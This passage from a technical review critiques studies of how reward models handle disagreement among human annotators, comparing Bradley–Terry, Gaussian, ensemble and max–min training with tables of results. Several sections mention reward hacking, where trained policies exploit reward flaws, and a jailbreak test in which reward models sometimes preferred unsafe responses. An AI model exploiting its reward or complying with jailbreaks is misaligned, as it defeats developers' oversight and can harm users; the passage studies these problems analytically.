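| Mean and variance, same votes | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, plus ties and strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| One score, trained on ratings | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Distribution, trained on ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

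A small margin is a poor sign of conflict, however good the BT model is, because ties also have small margins.

The mean-and-variance model trained on the same votes as BT gives the closest comparison. Its AUROC for detecting contested pairs was roughly 0.1 higher, but it was more than 10 points worse at predicting votes. Even the gain in detection is doubtful, because the researchers tuned the detection rule only for the mean-and-variance models. That rule combined the gap between the means with the two spreads, and they set the balance using 500 development pairs. The rule for BT treated a small margin as the sign of conflict and had nothing to tune. BT's AUROC on MultiPref was below 0.5, which means that it tended to give contested pairs *larger* margins than other pairs. Reversing the rule would have raised its AUROC to 0.562, slightly above the mean-and-variance model's 0.549. The same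 reversal would raise Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter single-score reward model, from 0.400 to 0.600. A likely reason is that people can hold strong opposing views only about responses that differ a lot, and such responses also tend to get different rewards.

The improved mean-and-variance model had more information than BT. It learned to predict whether an annotator would call a pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. During training it also used the share of ties to estimate how closely the two responses' scores are correlated, which partly corrects for treating them as independent. With this extra information, it predicted votes as well as the best BT model, which scored 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, and was better at detecting disagreement. But a BT-style model can also learn from ties and strengths of preference, and the experiment doesn't include one that does.

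The ratings in HelpSteer2 provide better evidence for distributions. Both models in the last two rows learned from individual ratings on a five-point scale. One predicts a single number, and the other predicts the probability of each rating and flags responses likely to receive both the lowest and the highest. AUROC was 0.481 for the single-score model and 0.648 for the distribution model. Reversing the single-score model's rule would raise its AUROC only to 0.519. The distribution model was 1.6 points less accurate here, but when several people have rated each response, a distribution can reveal conflict that a single score misses.

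Zhang and colleagues applied this detector to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which a language model judges the answers. They scored answers from five leading chatbots and read the 50 prompts with the most divisive answers. In 42% of these, some chatbots complied while others refused, and in 16% the request was unclear. They labelled only these 50, so it isn't clear how much rarer such cases are in the rest of the benchmark. Still, a developer could use a detector like this to decide which prompts need more annotators, even if it doesn't improve the ranking of responses.

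### One score against a mean and a variance

Fang and colleagues trained BT and Gaussian models on the same soft labels, so their experiment is the most direct test of whether a variance output helps. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" are reward models. They also trained BT models on majority labels, and "anchored" Gaussian models with extra labels marking each response as good, normal or bad.

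One of the two benchmarks, PPE-P, consists of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The next table gives the smallest and largest models' Brier scores on PPE-P. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.250.

| Training data and model size | BT, majority labels | BT, soft labels | Gaussian, soft labels | Anchored Gaussian (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 0.288 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.243–0.247 |
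| HelpSteer2, 1B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.263 | 0.241–0.252 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.275 | 0.254–0.258 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 0.310 | 0.262 | 0.260 | 0.245–0.249 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 0.275 | 0.234 | 0.233 | 0.228–0.232 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 0.235 | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.229–0.234 |

Switching from majority labels to soft labels usually changed the Brier score far more than adding a variance did. Soft labels improved the score by about 0.04 or more in three rows and by 0.015 in a fourth, but made it worse for the large HelpSteer2 model. The Gaussian model improved on soft-label BT by about 0.002 or less in five rows and was 0.022 worse in the sixth. Anyone who compared a Gaussian model only with majority-label BT would have found a large gain on MultiPref and wrongly attributed nearly all of it to the variance.

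The 3-billion-parameter models show the same pattern. When trained on HelpSteer3, the Gaussian model scored 0.264 on PPE-P and soft-label BT scored 0.267, where lower is better. When trained on MultiPref, the Gaussian model was worse, at 0.242 against 0.236. According to Fang and colleagues, Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, also found that Gaussian models performed about as well as BT.

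On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is meant to be clearly better, the results vary more. The Gaussian model's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below soft-label BT (HelpSteer2, 1B) to 5.7 points above it (MultiPref, 8B). Some of this is probably chance variation between training runs. The smallest BT model trained on MultiPref got 44.7% of RewardBench pairs right, which is worse than guessing, so a difference of a few points between models trained on such small datasets is weak evidence that one method is better.

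Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about variance. Before training, the researchers discarded every pair whose votes were evenly split, including some where opposing camps' votes cancel out. Neither benchmark records vote shares. A model that predicts shares well should still get a better Brier score on single votes, but pairs with a clear winner have little disagreement to model.

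Many of the models were also badly overconfident on Chatbot Arena votes. Always predicting 50% gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, and the 3-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer3 did worse: soft-label BT scored 0.862, the Gaussian model 0.932 and the anchored models 0.732–0.782. They still chose the preferred response 60–63% of the time, so dividing all their margins by a suitable constant would probably correct most of the overconfidence. A developer can choose this constant using a few held-out votes, which is just as easy with one score as with a distribution. Comparisons of calibration would be fairer if researchers rescaled every model this way first.

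### Extra labels from stronger models

The anchored models are the clearest success in the experiment. In theory, their extra labels help by fixing the scale of the mean and the variance, but the gains may come from the information they add about quality.

The labels come from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from one of two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4, which grade each response on six qualities. The researchers labelled the bottom quarter of each source's scores as bad and the top quarter as good. The results below are from RewardBench, for 3-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer3.

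| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy of the label source itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | – |
| BT, soft labels | 79.4% | 0.169 | – |
| Gaussian | 78.7% | 0.168 | – |
| Anchored, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.9% | 0.167 | 86.1% |
| Anchored, Skywork | 82.7% | 0.147 | 93.1% |
| Anchored, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 0.141 | 81.7% |

All three sources are more accurate on this benchmark than the models trained on human votes alone, so their labels could transfer some information about quality to the anchored models. The Skywork model is 10 points more accurate than the model it helps to train and has the same number of parameters, so a developer who cared only about RewardBench could use Skywork directly.

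The natural control is a BT reward trained on the same labels, but Fang and colleagues do not include one in their main results or appendices. It would be easy to build by adding the loss on these labels to the usual BT loss. With one score $r$ per response and fixed noise, the probability that a response exceeds threshold $\tau_k$ is $\sigma(r-\tau_k)$. If this model matched the anchored Gaussian model, the improvement would come from the labels rather than the variance. The approach has some precedent, as the paper mentions earlier work that trains BT rewards with help from another model's scores.

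Some details favour the explanation that the labels give the model information about quality. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2 were already strong, and anchoring barely changed their accuracy on RewardBench. The plain Gaussian model got 88.2%, and the anchored versions got between 87.6% and 88.8%. On MultiPref, the plain Gaussian model was weaker, at 78.3%, and anchoring raised accuracy to between 80.7% and 83.1%.

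Other evidence suggests that anchoring does change what the variance output learns. Without anchors, the predicted mean and spread were strongly correlated across responses, so the spread added little to the mean. Anchors weakened this correlation. Fang and colleagues also simulated labels from utilities that followed normal distributions with different spreads. The anchored model recovered both the means and the spreads, and it still outperformed the plain Gaussian model when 40% of the labels were corrupted. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. But each simulated label is a fresh draw from the population's utilities, whereas Skywork gives a response the same score every time.

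The researchers then used their 3-billion-parameter reward models, trained on MultiPref, to choose among a small Llama model's responses and to train that model. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results on 500 prompts. In best-of-*N* selection, the Llama model wrote up to 64 responses to each prompt and a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked one. The anchored models picked better responses than the rest, while soft-label BT, majority-label BT and the plain Gaussian model performed about as well as each other. Scoring responses by a low quantile of the anchored distribution, instead of its mean, improved the picks further.

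The reward models differed more when Fang and colleagues used them to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained with the anchored rewards stayed good throughout. With the plain Gaussian reward or majority-label BT, quality soon fell as the policy learned to exploit flaws in the reward, but soft-label BT seems to have avoided this rapid decline. A variance output without anchors therefore gave no protection beyond what soft labels provided. UltraRM-13b also gives every response a single score, so these tests measure general quality and can't show whether a policy serves people who disagree.

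### Ensembles against a yes-or-no reward

Halpern and colleagues compared their ensembles with a different baseline, an ideal single reward that always predicts the majority choice but can only give a yes-or-no output. On held-out prompts from four datasets, two to four rewards were often enough to predict the human vote shares with lower squared error than this baseline, and the improvement levelled off at about six rewards.

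The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the ideal reward can only vote yes or no. This is a severe handicap, even though the ideal reward knows every majority and no trained model could. If a share $p$ of annotators back the majority response, the ideal reward has an error of $(1-p)^2$. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts 50% has an error of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$, which is lower whenever $p < \tfrac34$.

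| Majority share | Ideal yes-or-no reward | Always predicting 50% | Perfect soft-label BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0 |

The ideal yes-or-no reward's error minus that of the constant prediction is $0.75-p$, where $p$ is the majority share, so the average difference depends only on the average majority share. With the shares that Halpern and colleagues report, always predicting 50% would beat the ideal reward by 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and by 0.12 on MultiPref if the doubtful 63% figure is right. It would lose by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and by 0.09 on the Reddit summaries. Beating the ideal reward is therefore a real achievement only on the Reddit summaries, where annotators agree most.

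The baseline doesn't limit a BT model if we treat its output as a probability. Halpern and colleagues already had such a model, because they train the first reward in each ensemble so that $\sigma$ of its margin matches the vote shares. But they then convert its margin into a yes-or-no vote and don't report how accurate the probabilities were. With that accuracy for each dataset, we could tell whether eight rewards predict vote shares better than one.

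They explain the choice in Appendix E. They treat a single reward's output as binary and measure it by *regret*, the extra disagreement with annotators compared with always siding with the majority. They use the Brier score only for the ensemble. This suits their aim of training a separate policy on each reward, but as a test of predicting votes, the comparison leaves out the strongest single-reward competitor.

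### Matching the spread of people's ratings

Predicting a range of ratings is a different task from predicting a vote, and a BT reward isn't designed for it, so a distributional model should have its best chance there. Wang and colleagues drew 32 scores per response from their diffusion model and compared them with the 0-to-4 ratings that several people gave the same response in HelpSteer2.

They used three simple baselines. The first predicts the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every response, the second replaces that mix with a single bell curve, and the third predicts a single value. The table gives two of their measures. Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. Misplaced probability, which is half of the paper's $L_1$ distance, is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong ratings.

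| Prediction | Helpfulness: distance | Helpfulness: misplaced | Correctness: distance | Correctness: misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 45.4% | 0.846 | 50.3% |
| Same mix of ratings for every response | 1.030 | 50.6% | 1.019 | 49.7% |
| Same bell curve for every response | 1.032 | 52.7% | 1.024 | 52.6% |
| Point prediction | 1.032 | 70.4% | 0.995 | 69.3% |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model did best on both distance and misplaced probability. For correctness, it had the smallest distance, but the fixed mix of ratings misplaced slightly less probability and had a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence, the paper's third measure (0.224 versus 0.251).

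Even a perfect model would misplace much of the probability here, because only three to five people rated each response. If the true chances of ratings 2, 3 and 4 were 30%, 40% and 30%, and three people rated the response, predicting these chances exactly would still misplace 32% of the probability on average. The diffusion model's 45% is therefore better than it looks, and its five-point gain over a fixed mix is a larger share of the possible improvement than it would be if a perfect model misplaced none.

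None of the baselines resembles a good single-score model. A reward model that predicts one number for each response can still produce a distribution if the developer adds the same spread around every prediction, much as BT adds the same noise to every comparison. The whole distribution would then shift up for good responses and down for bad ones. The first two baselines can't shift, and the third has no spread, so the diffusion model could have beaten all three just by predicting the average rating reasonably well. It also learned a little about spread, since its scores formed separate clusters somewhat more often on contested responses, but we can't tell from the distances how much that helped.

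Wang and colleagues also compared reward models on six standard tests of choosing the better response. Their diffusion model averaged 66.2. They consider the comparison with ArmoRM (62.3) and QRM (64.1) the most controlled, and credit the improvement to the new output layer because, they say, all three used the same data and underlying model. But QRM is built on a later version of Llama than the diffusion model is. A simpler comparison is with FsfairX, the earlier reward model whose frozen network the diffusion model uses. With its original single-score output, FsfairX averaged 64.3, which is 1.9 points lower. About two thirds of that difference comes from one test, RMB, and FsfairX was ahead on two of the other five. The diffusion model was also trained on 569,000 additional rated examples, so the right control would be a new single-score output trained on those examples.

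The model averages its 32 samples into one number before ranking responses, so for accuracy the distribution is mostly an indirect way to estimate its own mean. On RewardBench v2, accuracy rose from 56.5% with one sample to 65.6% with 32, because averaging reduced the random variation between samples. Better data seems to matter much more than the form of the output. Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter model, which gives one score per response, averaged 76.9 on the same tests.

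### Adjusting the margin of a single reward

Developers can also use information about disagreement while keeping a single score. The simplest way is to use soft labels. Another is to require a larger gap between the scores of two responses when people are likely to agree about them. Meta did this for its Llama 2 models, using labels such as "significantly better".

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, set the required gap with synthetic votes. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. If $k$ of $n$ synthetic votes favour the first response, the required gap and the loss are

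$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2},\qquad -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

A unanimous vote gives $m=1$, and an even split gives $m=0$, which leaves the ordinary BT loss.

The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs from six datasets. They averaged three annotators' estimates of how many people out of ten would prefer each response.

| Test pairs | Average error, BT | Average error, BT with margin | Correlation, BT | Correlation, BT with margin |
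|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several good answers (106) | 26.3 points | 23.4 points | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompt has one correct answer (44) | 16.3 points | 15.8 points | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| From datasets used in training (100) | 21.8 points | 19.8 points | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| From other datasets (50) | 26.5 points | 23.8 points | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The improvement is concentrated on prompts with several good answers, where people have the most room to disagree. It is modest given how small the test was, since with 50 pairs each correlation has a standard error of more than 0.1. The researchers tuned the new model's learning rate but used a ready-made model as the BT baseline. As with the anchored models, the extra information came from a much larger language model.

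The margin loss isn't designed to match vote shares. If the synthetic votes reproduced the true shares exactly and the training data contained unlimited single human votes, the loss would be lowest when the model predicted 61% for a 60–40 pair and 95% for a 90–10 pair, which exaggerates agreement where it is already high. Under the same assumptions, using the ten synthetic votes as a soft label would give 60% and 90% without a new loss function. Padmakumar and colleagues don't test this alternative, so it is hard to say whether the margin itself helped or whether any use of the synthetic votes would have done as well.

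A margin can also come from the reward model itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that play fictional characters, where judgements of quality are especially subjective. Its reward model can still generate text, and the required gap between the two rewards depends on how much more likely the model is to generate the chosen response than the rejected one. Rewards are therefore pushed further apart on pairs where the text generator agrees with the annotator. Because this margin uses no annotator votes, it reflects the model's own confidence and may have little to do with how much people disagree. The full method ranked preferences 13% better than a conventional BT model, but it also added training data from a pool of 20,000 unlabelled pairs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone.

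## Does it change what the trained model does?

An estimate of how much annotators disagree changes the trained policy only if the developer scores, selects or trains differently because of it. If training uses only each response's average score, the estimate has no effect on the policy, even if the developer can predict votes perfectly.

### Five uses for disagreement

Suppose this time that two equally large groups of users score three wedding notes as follows.

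| Note | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean | Minimum | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joking | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentimental | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The joking note has a higher mean than the plain one, but a lower minimum and 1% quantile. A developer who had only the means couldn't apply either cautious rule, because a note that everybody scored 2.5 would have the same mean as the joking note but a higher minimum and 1% quantile.

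Scoring by a low quantile guards against responses that a sizeable share of people dislike, without the developer needing to know who those people are. But the 1% quantile can miss the objections of a group that makes up less than 1% of users, while scoring by the minimum across groups protects groups of any size.

**Protecting the worst-off group** means choosing the policy whose lowest average reward across groups is as high as possible. In this example, that policy alternates between the joking and sentimental notes, which gives each group 2.5 on average, compared with 2 from the plain note. Always writing the joking note has the same overall mean of 2.5 but leaves the second group with 0.

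**Avoiding responses that some group would reject** is stricter, because the alternating policy gives half its readers a note they score at 0. A developer could rule out any response that a group scores below 1, which leaves only the plain note. This requires a separate score for each group and a cut-off that means the same thing for every group.

**Varying the answers** serves different tastes at different times. If the first group grew to 60% of users, the joking note would have a mean of 3 and the sentimental one a mean of 2. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a reference model that writes both equally often, training on the mean would make the joking note about 22,000 times as common as the sentimental one. Separate policies trained on several rewards, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, would stay closer to 60–40. A single answer can also cover several reasonable views, the aim of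 *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the third of three responses was the top choice on only 14 of 107 prompts, but most annotators accepted it on 73. Ties explain part of this gap, since only three people judged each prompt.

**Asking or abstaining** helps when different users need different answers. If the chatbot asks which note the user wants, everyone gets a 5 instead of 2.5 on average. The gain, before subtracting the annoyance of the question, is

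$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_y r(y;u)\big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}_u\big[r(y;u)\big]$$

If everyone scored both notes at 2.5, their means would be the same as before, but asking would gain nothing.

### How much of the disagreement reaches the policy

A low quantile is one number per response, so a developer can train on it as on a pooled reward. Protecting the worst-off group also reduces to training on a single reward. *MPO* (2025) relates it to training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights that make the objective as low as possible. With a KL penalty, the resulting policy is the best one for that average. But the developer needs separate group rewards to find the weights.

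The training algorithm can also remove information about disagreement. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Responses with positive advantages become more likely. If the sample contains two responses, their advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the margin between their rewards. A margin of 0.41, from a 60–40 vote, therefore pushes the policy as hard as a margin of 4.6, from a 99–1 vote. In larger samples, multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by ten still leaves the advantages unchanged. A Bradley–Terry reward can express disagreement only through small margins, so careful calibration may be wasted on a policy trained this way. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous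 Preference Alignment* (2026) instead compares each reward with past rewards for the same cluster of users. It reports a higher average reward than standard GRPO, though for personalised models.

### Low quantiles and jailbreaks

In the best-known test of cautious scoring, from 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving an answer it should refuse. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. The researchers counted how often reward models preferred the unsafe one. The models were based on Llama 2 and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

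| Reward model | Score used | Preferred the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, both | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
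| Categorical, both | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. When responses were scored by their mean reward, both distributional models ranked the unsafe response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from scoring by a low quantile instead, which lowered helpfulness accuracy by about 2 points compared with the standard model. For example, one jailbreak asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the unsafe article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a wider spread, so the refusal had the higher 1% quantile.

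The mean-and-variance model improves on the standard model by a net 9 pairs out of 187, which is a small gain. The categorical model improves on it by a net 22 pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The hidden context in this experiment was a known mixture of two labelling goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels and ordinary requests with helpfulness labels, so the models could infer the goal from the prompt. The researchers therefore had to hide the goal by using GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. A developer with the original data would need the method less, and one who knew the goal behind each label could train two rewards and combine them.

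A developer could also make a standard model more cautious by giving harmlessness labels more weight. Choosing at random between the combined model and the harmlessness model would match the 13.4% rate with a helpfulness accuracy of about 58%. The categorical model's 66.2% is clearly better, but a single reward trained on a reweighted mixture might also beat 58%, and the experiment doesn't include one.

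Nobody trained a policy on these rewards. Training would push a policy towards new responses with high scores, and these may include unsafe ones that the reward model mistakenly gives a narrow spread. In a talk on the work, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers describes detecting hidden context as the method's main use.

### Searching for Pareto-optimal rewards

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, ran the same jailbreak test with a set of reward functions instead of a distribution. Their method starts with many random versions of a reward model's last layer. It shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, discarding every version that gets the current comparison wrong, unless that would discard them all. The survivor joins the next generation. After many rounds with different shuffles,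 the method adds random noise to the survivors and repeats the selection.

The order of the comparisons determines which goal the survivor favours when the two conflict. If a helpfulness comparison comes first, the survivor will favour helpfulness. Over many shuffles, the set should contain candidates that favour each goal. Each survivor is also Pareto-optimal within its starting pool, meaning that no other candidate gets all the same comparisons right and at least one more.

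The paper proves that if annotators make no mistakes, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal policy isn't necessarily the best one for any group. With real labels, a policy could be Pareto-optimal because it is the only one that agrees with an annotator's mistake.

The average of these rewards scored the unsafe response higher in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, and had a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Using the 10% quantile of the set instead lowered the rate to 15.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the average, which is itself a single reward function with one score per response. The search produced a better single reward for this test, and accounting for disagreement within the set added only a net 5 pairs out of 187.

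The researchers trained policies in two simulated environments without language. In a small grid, half the simulated annotators wanted an agent to reach its goal through the top door and half through the bottom one. The method produced policies for both doors, while repeated training with an ordinary preference loss produced only policies that suited the same group. In a robotics benchmark, where one group preferred speed and the other slow, safe movements, the method tended to find better policies for each group and better compromises between them. Somebody still has to choose a policy from the set. For the language model, the researchers learned rewards but did not use them to train a policy.

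### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained language models for the worst-off group. Their method first uses a form of expectation–maximisation that assigns each annotator wholly to one group, and learns a reward for each group. It then repeats two steps:

1. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy.
2. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward.

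The motivation for max–min training is a theorem that a policy trained on a pooled reward falls short for any group with distinctive preferences, and that the shortfall is larger for smaller groups. The theorem measures this shortfall against a policy made only for that group. If two groups want opposite things, every shared policy, including a max–min policy, falls short for at least one of them by this standard.

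In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while max–min training produced positive, short ones. But a review can easily be both, so training on an equally weighted average of the two rewards might also have worked.

The larger test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups whose annotators GPT-4 simulated. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's, averaged over the three pairs.

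| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max–min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled reward, groups equal | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward, first group twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The pooled reward clearly worked less well for the second group as that group's share of the data shrank. For one pair, its accuracy on that group's comparisons fell from 70% to 42%. But the max–min model appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so the second row is the fair comparison. The second group's advantage there is 4 points, with a standard error of about 6 points because each test used only 50 prompts. Balancing the groups in the data would have recovered nearly two thirds of the gap between the last row and the first. The experiment also lacks a policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards, which would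 show whether the max–min rule itself helps.

Max–min training needs a good reward for the group that may supply the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max–min training served the minority poorly when that group made up less than about 20% of the data. Their alternative adds a layer that all groups share and keeps only a few weights specific to each group, so the majority's comparisons help the model learn what the groups have in common.

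They tested it on reviews and on school mathematics problems. For the reviews, both groups liked brevity this time, and the minority mainly wanted a positive tone. For the mathematics problems, everyone wanted correct answers, but the minority also wanted detailed, step-by-step questions and explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: max–min | Reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: max–min | Mathematics: shared layer |
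|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max–min with the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The shared layer helped at every minority share tested on the reviews, but on mathematics it helped only when the minority was 10% or less. Plain max–min training did worse on mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large. The researchers also built into their experiments the common ground that the shared layer is meant to find. Their main comparison is with max–min training, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on a pooled reward.

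### Who counts as worst off?

The case for max–min training is that raising the average score can mean large losses for a few people in exchange for small gains for many. If 90% of users went from a score of 2 to 2.3 and the rest fell to 0, the average would rise to 2.07. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the egalitarian principle that a society should raise its lowest level of welfare as far as it can.

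Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't show who has the lowest welfare, which is why their Proposition 3.1 excludes the max–min rule. In the earlier example of this proposition, the first type of user scores responses A and B at 3 and 0, and the second type scores them at 1 and 5. Without a KL penalty, the max–min policy produces A 71% of the time, which gives both types an average score of 2.14. Adding 4 to both of the first type's scores changes no votes, but the policy then produces A only 14% of the time.

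A reward model trained on comparisons adds to each group's rewards a constant whose value depends on incidental details of training. If one group's constant is low enough, that group always appears worst off, and max–min training becomes ordinary training on that group's reward. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy is most spread out over responses. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any ideal policy, so this test also depends on a choice of zero point.

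Low quantiles have the same weakness, because shifting one group's scores changes the spread as well as the mean. The 1% quantile in the jailbreak experiment depends on how the model turned votes into distributions, and may not measure how much anyone would mind a response.

The objection concerns what can be inferred from votes, so it doesn't refute the egalitarian principle. A developer can collect other data, for example by asking people whether each response is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did. A developer can also use the fixed baseline mentioned earlier, such as each group's average reward under the reference model. But if the reference model writes A and B equally often, any shift towards A hurts the second type and any shift towards B hurts the first, so the max–min policy would stay at 50–50. Measuring gains this way protects the status quo, even if one group was already much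 worse off.

### Training on real people's ratings

The policy-level tests above used simulated annotators. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses, mostly to prompts about gender, on a five-point scale. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity.

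| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than using the majority rating did. But using the average rating, which gives each response only one number, worked about as well. Each of the five versions also trains one ordinary DPO policy with one implicit reward. The benefit therefore seems to come from not discarding ratings, which is also the advantage of soft labels over majority labels. The last row also had little data, since people disagreed on about 85% of responses.

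Who the raters were also mattered, though less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Agreement within each demographic group was low, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.33 and 0.44. A separate reward for each group would therefore still combine many conflicting ratings.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. When the researchers trained models to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.159, while GRPO lowered it by only 0.020. A lower score doesn't show that the people who disagreed were each better served, because one automatic judge scored every answer by the same standard.

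### Disagreement or general caution?

A cautious reward can improve a policy even if it doesn't measure how people differ. Training tends to push a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates (*reward hacking*), and anything that lowers the scores of unusual responses can reduce this. A learned distribution may be wide where people disagree, but also where the model has little data or the response is unusual.

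*SoliReward* (2025) trains reward models for generated video on ties as well as wins, without modelling annotators. The ties shrink the advantages that GRPO assigns to the top-ranked videos, so the policy gains less by exploiting small flaws in the reward. Similarly, in PPO tests by Fang and colleagues, soft labels seemed to prevent the rapid decline in quality that occurred with a plain variance output.

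The KL penalty also makes a policy more cautious, which can confound comparisons between methods. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, GRPO could over-optimise the reward until the model became unusable. The researchers prevented this by choosing a different KL penalty for each setting. If a distributional reward and a pooled one have different scales, the same KL penalty restrains their policies by different amounts, so the policies may behave differently for reasons unrelated to how each reward handles disagreement.

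To separate the two explanations, a developer could train policies on a single soft-label reward at several penalty strengths, then compare each distributional policy with the soft-label policy that drifts equally far from the reference model. A second control would replace the learned spread with the variation among several copies of the pooled reward, trained on the same data from different random starts. That variation reflects the model's own uncertainty and contains little direct information about divided opinions, so if it improves the policy just as much, the benefit comes from caution. A benefit from modelling disagreement should be largest on contested prompts and go mainly to the people whose preferences the pooled reward overrides.
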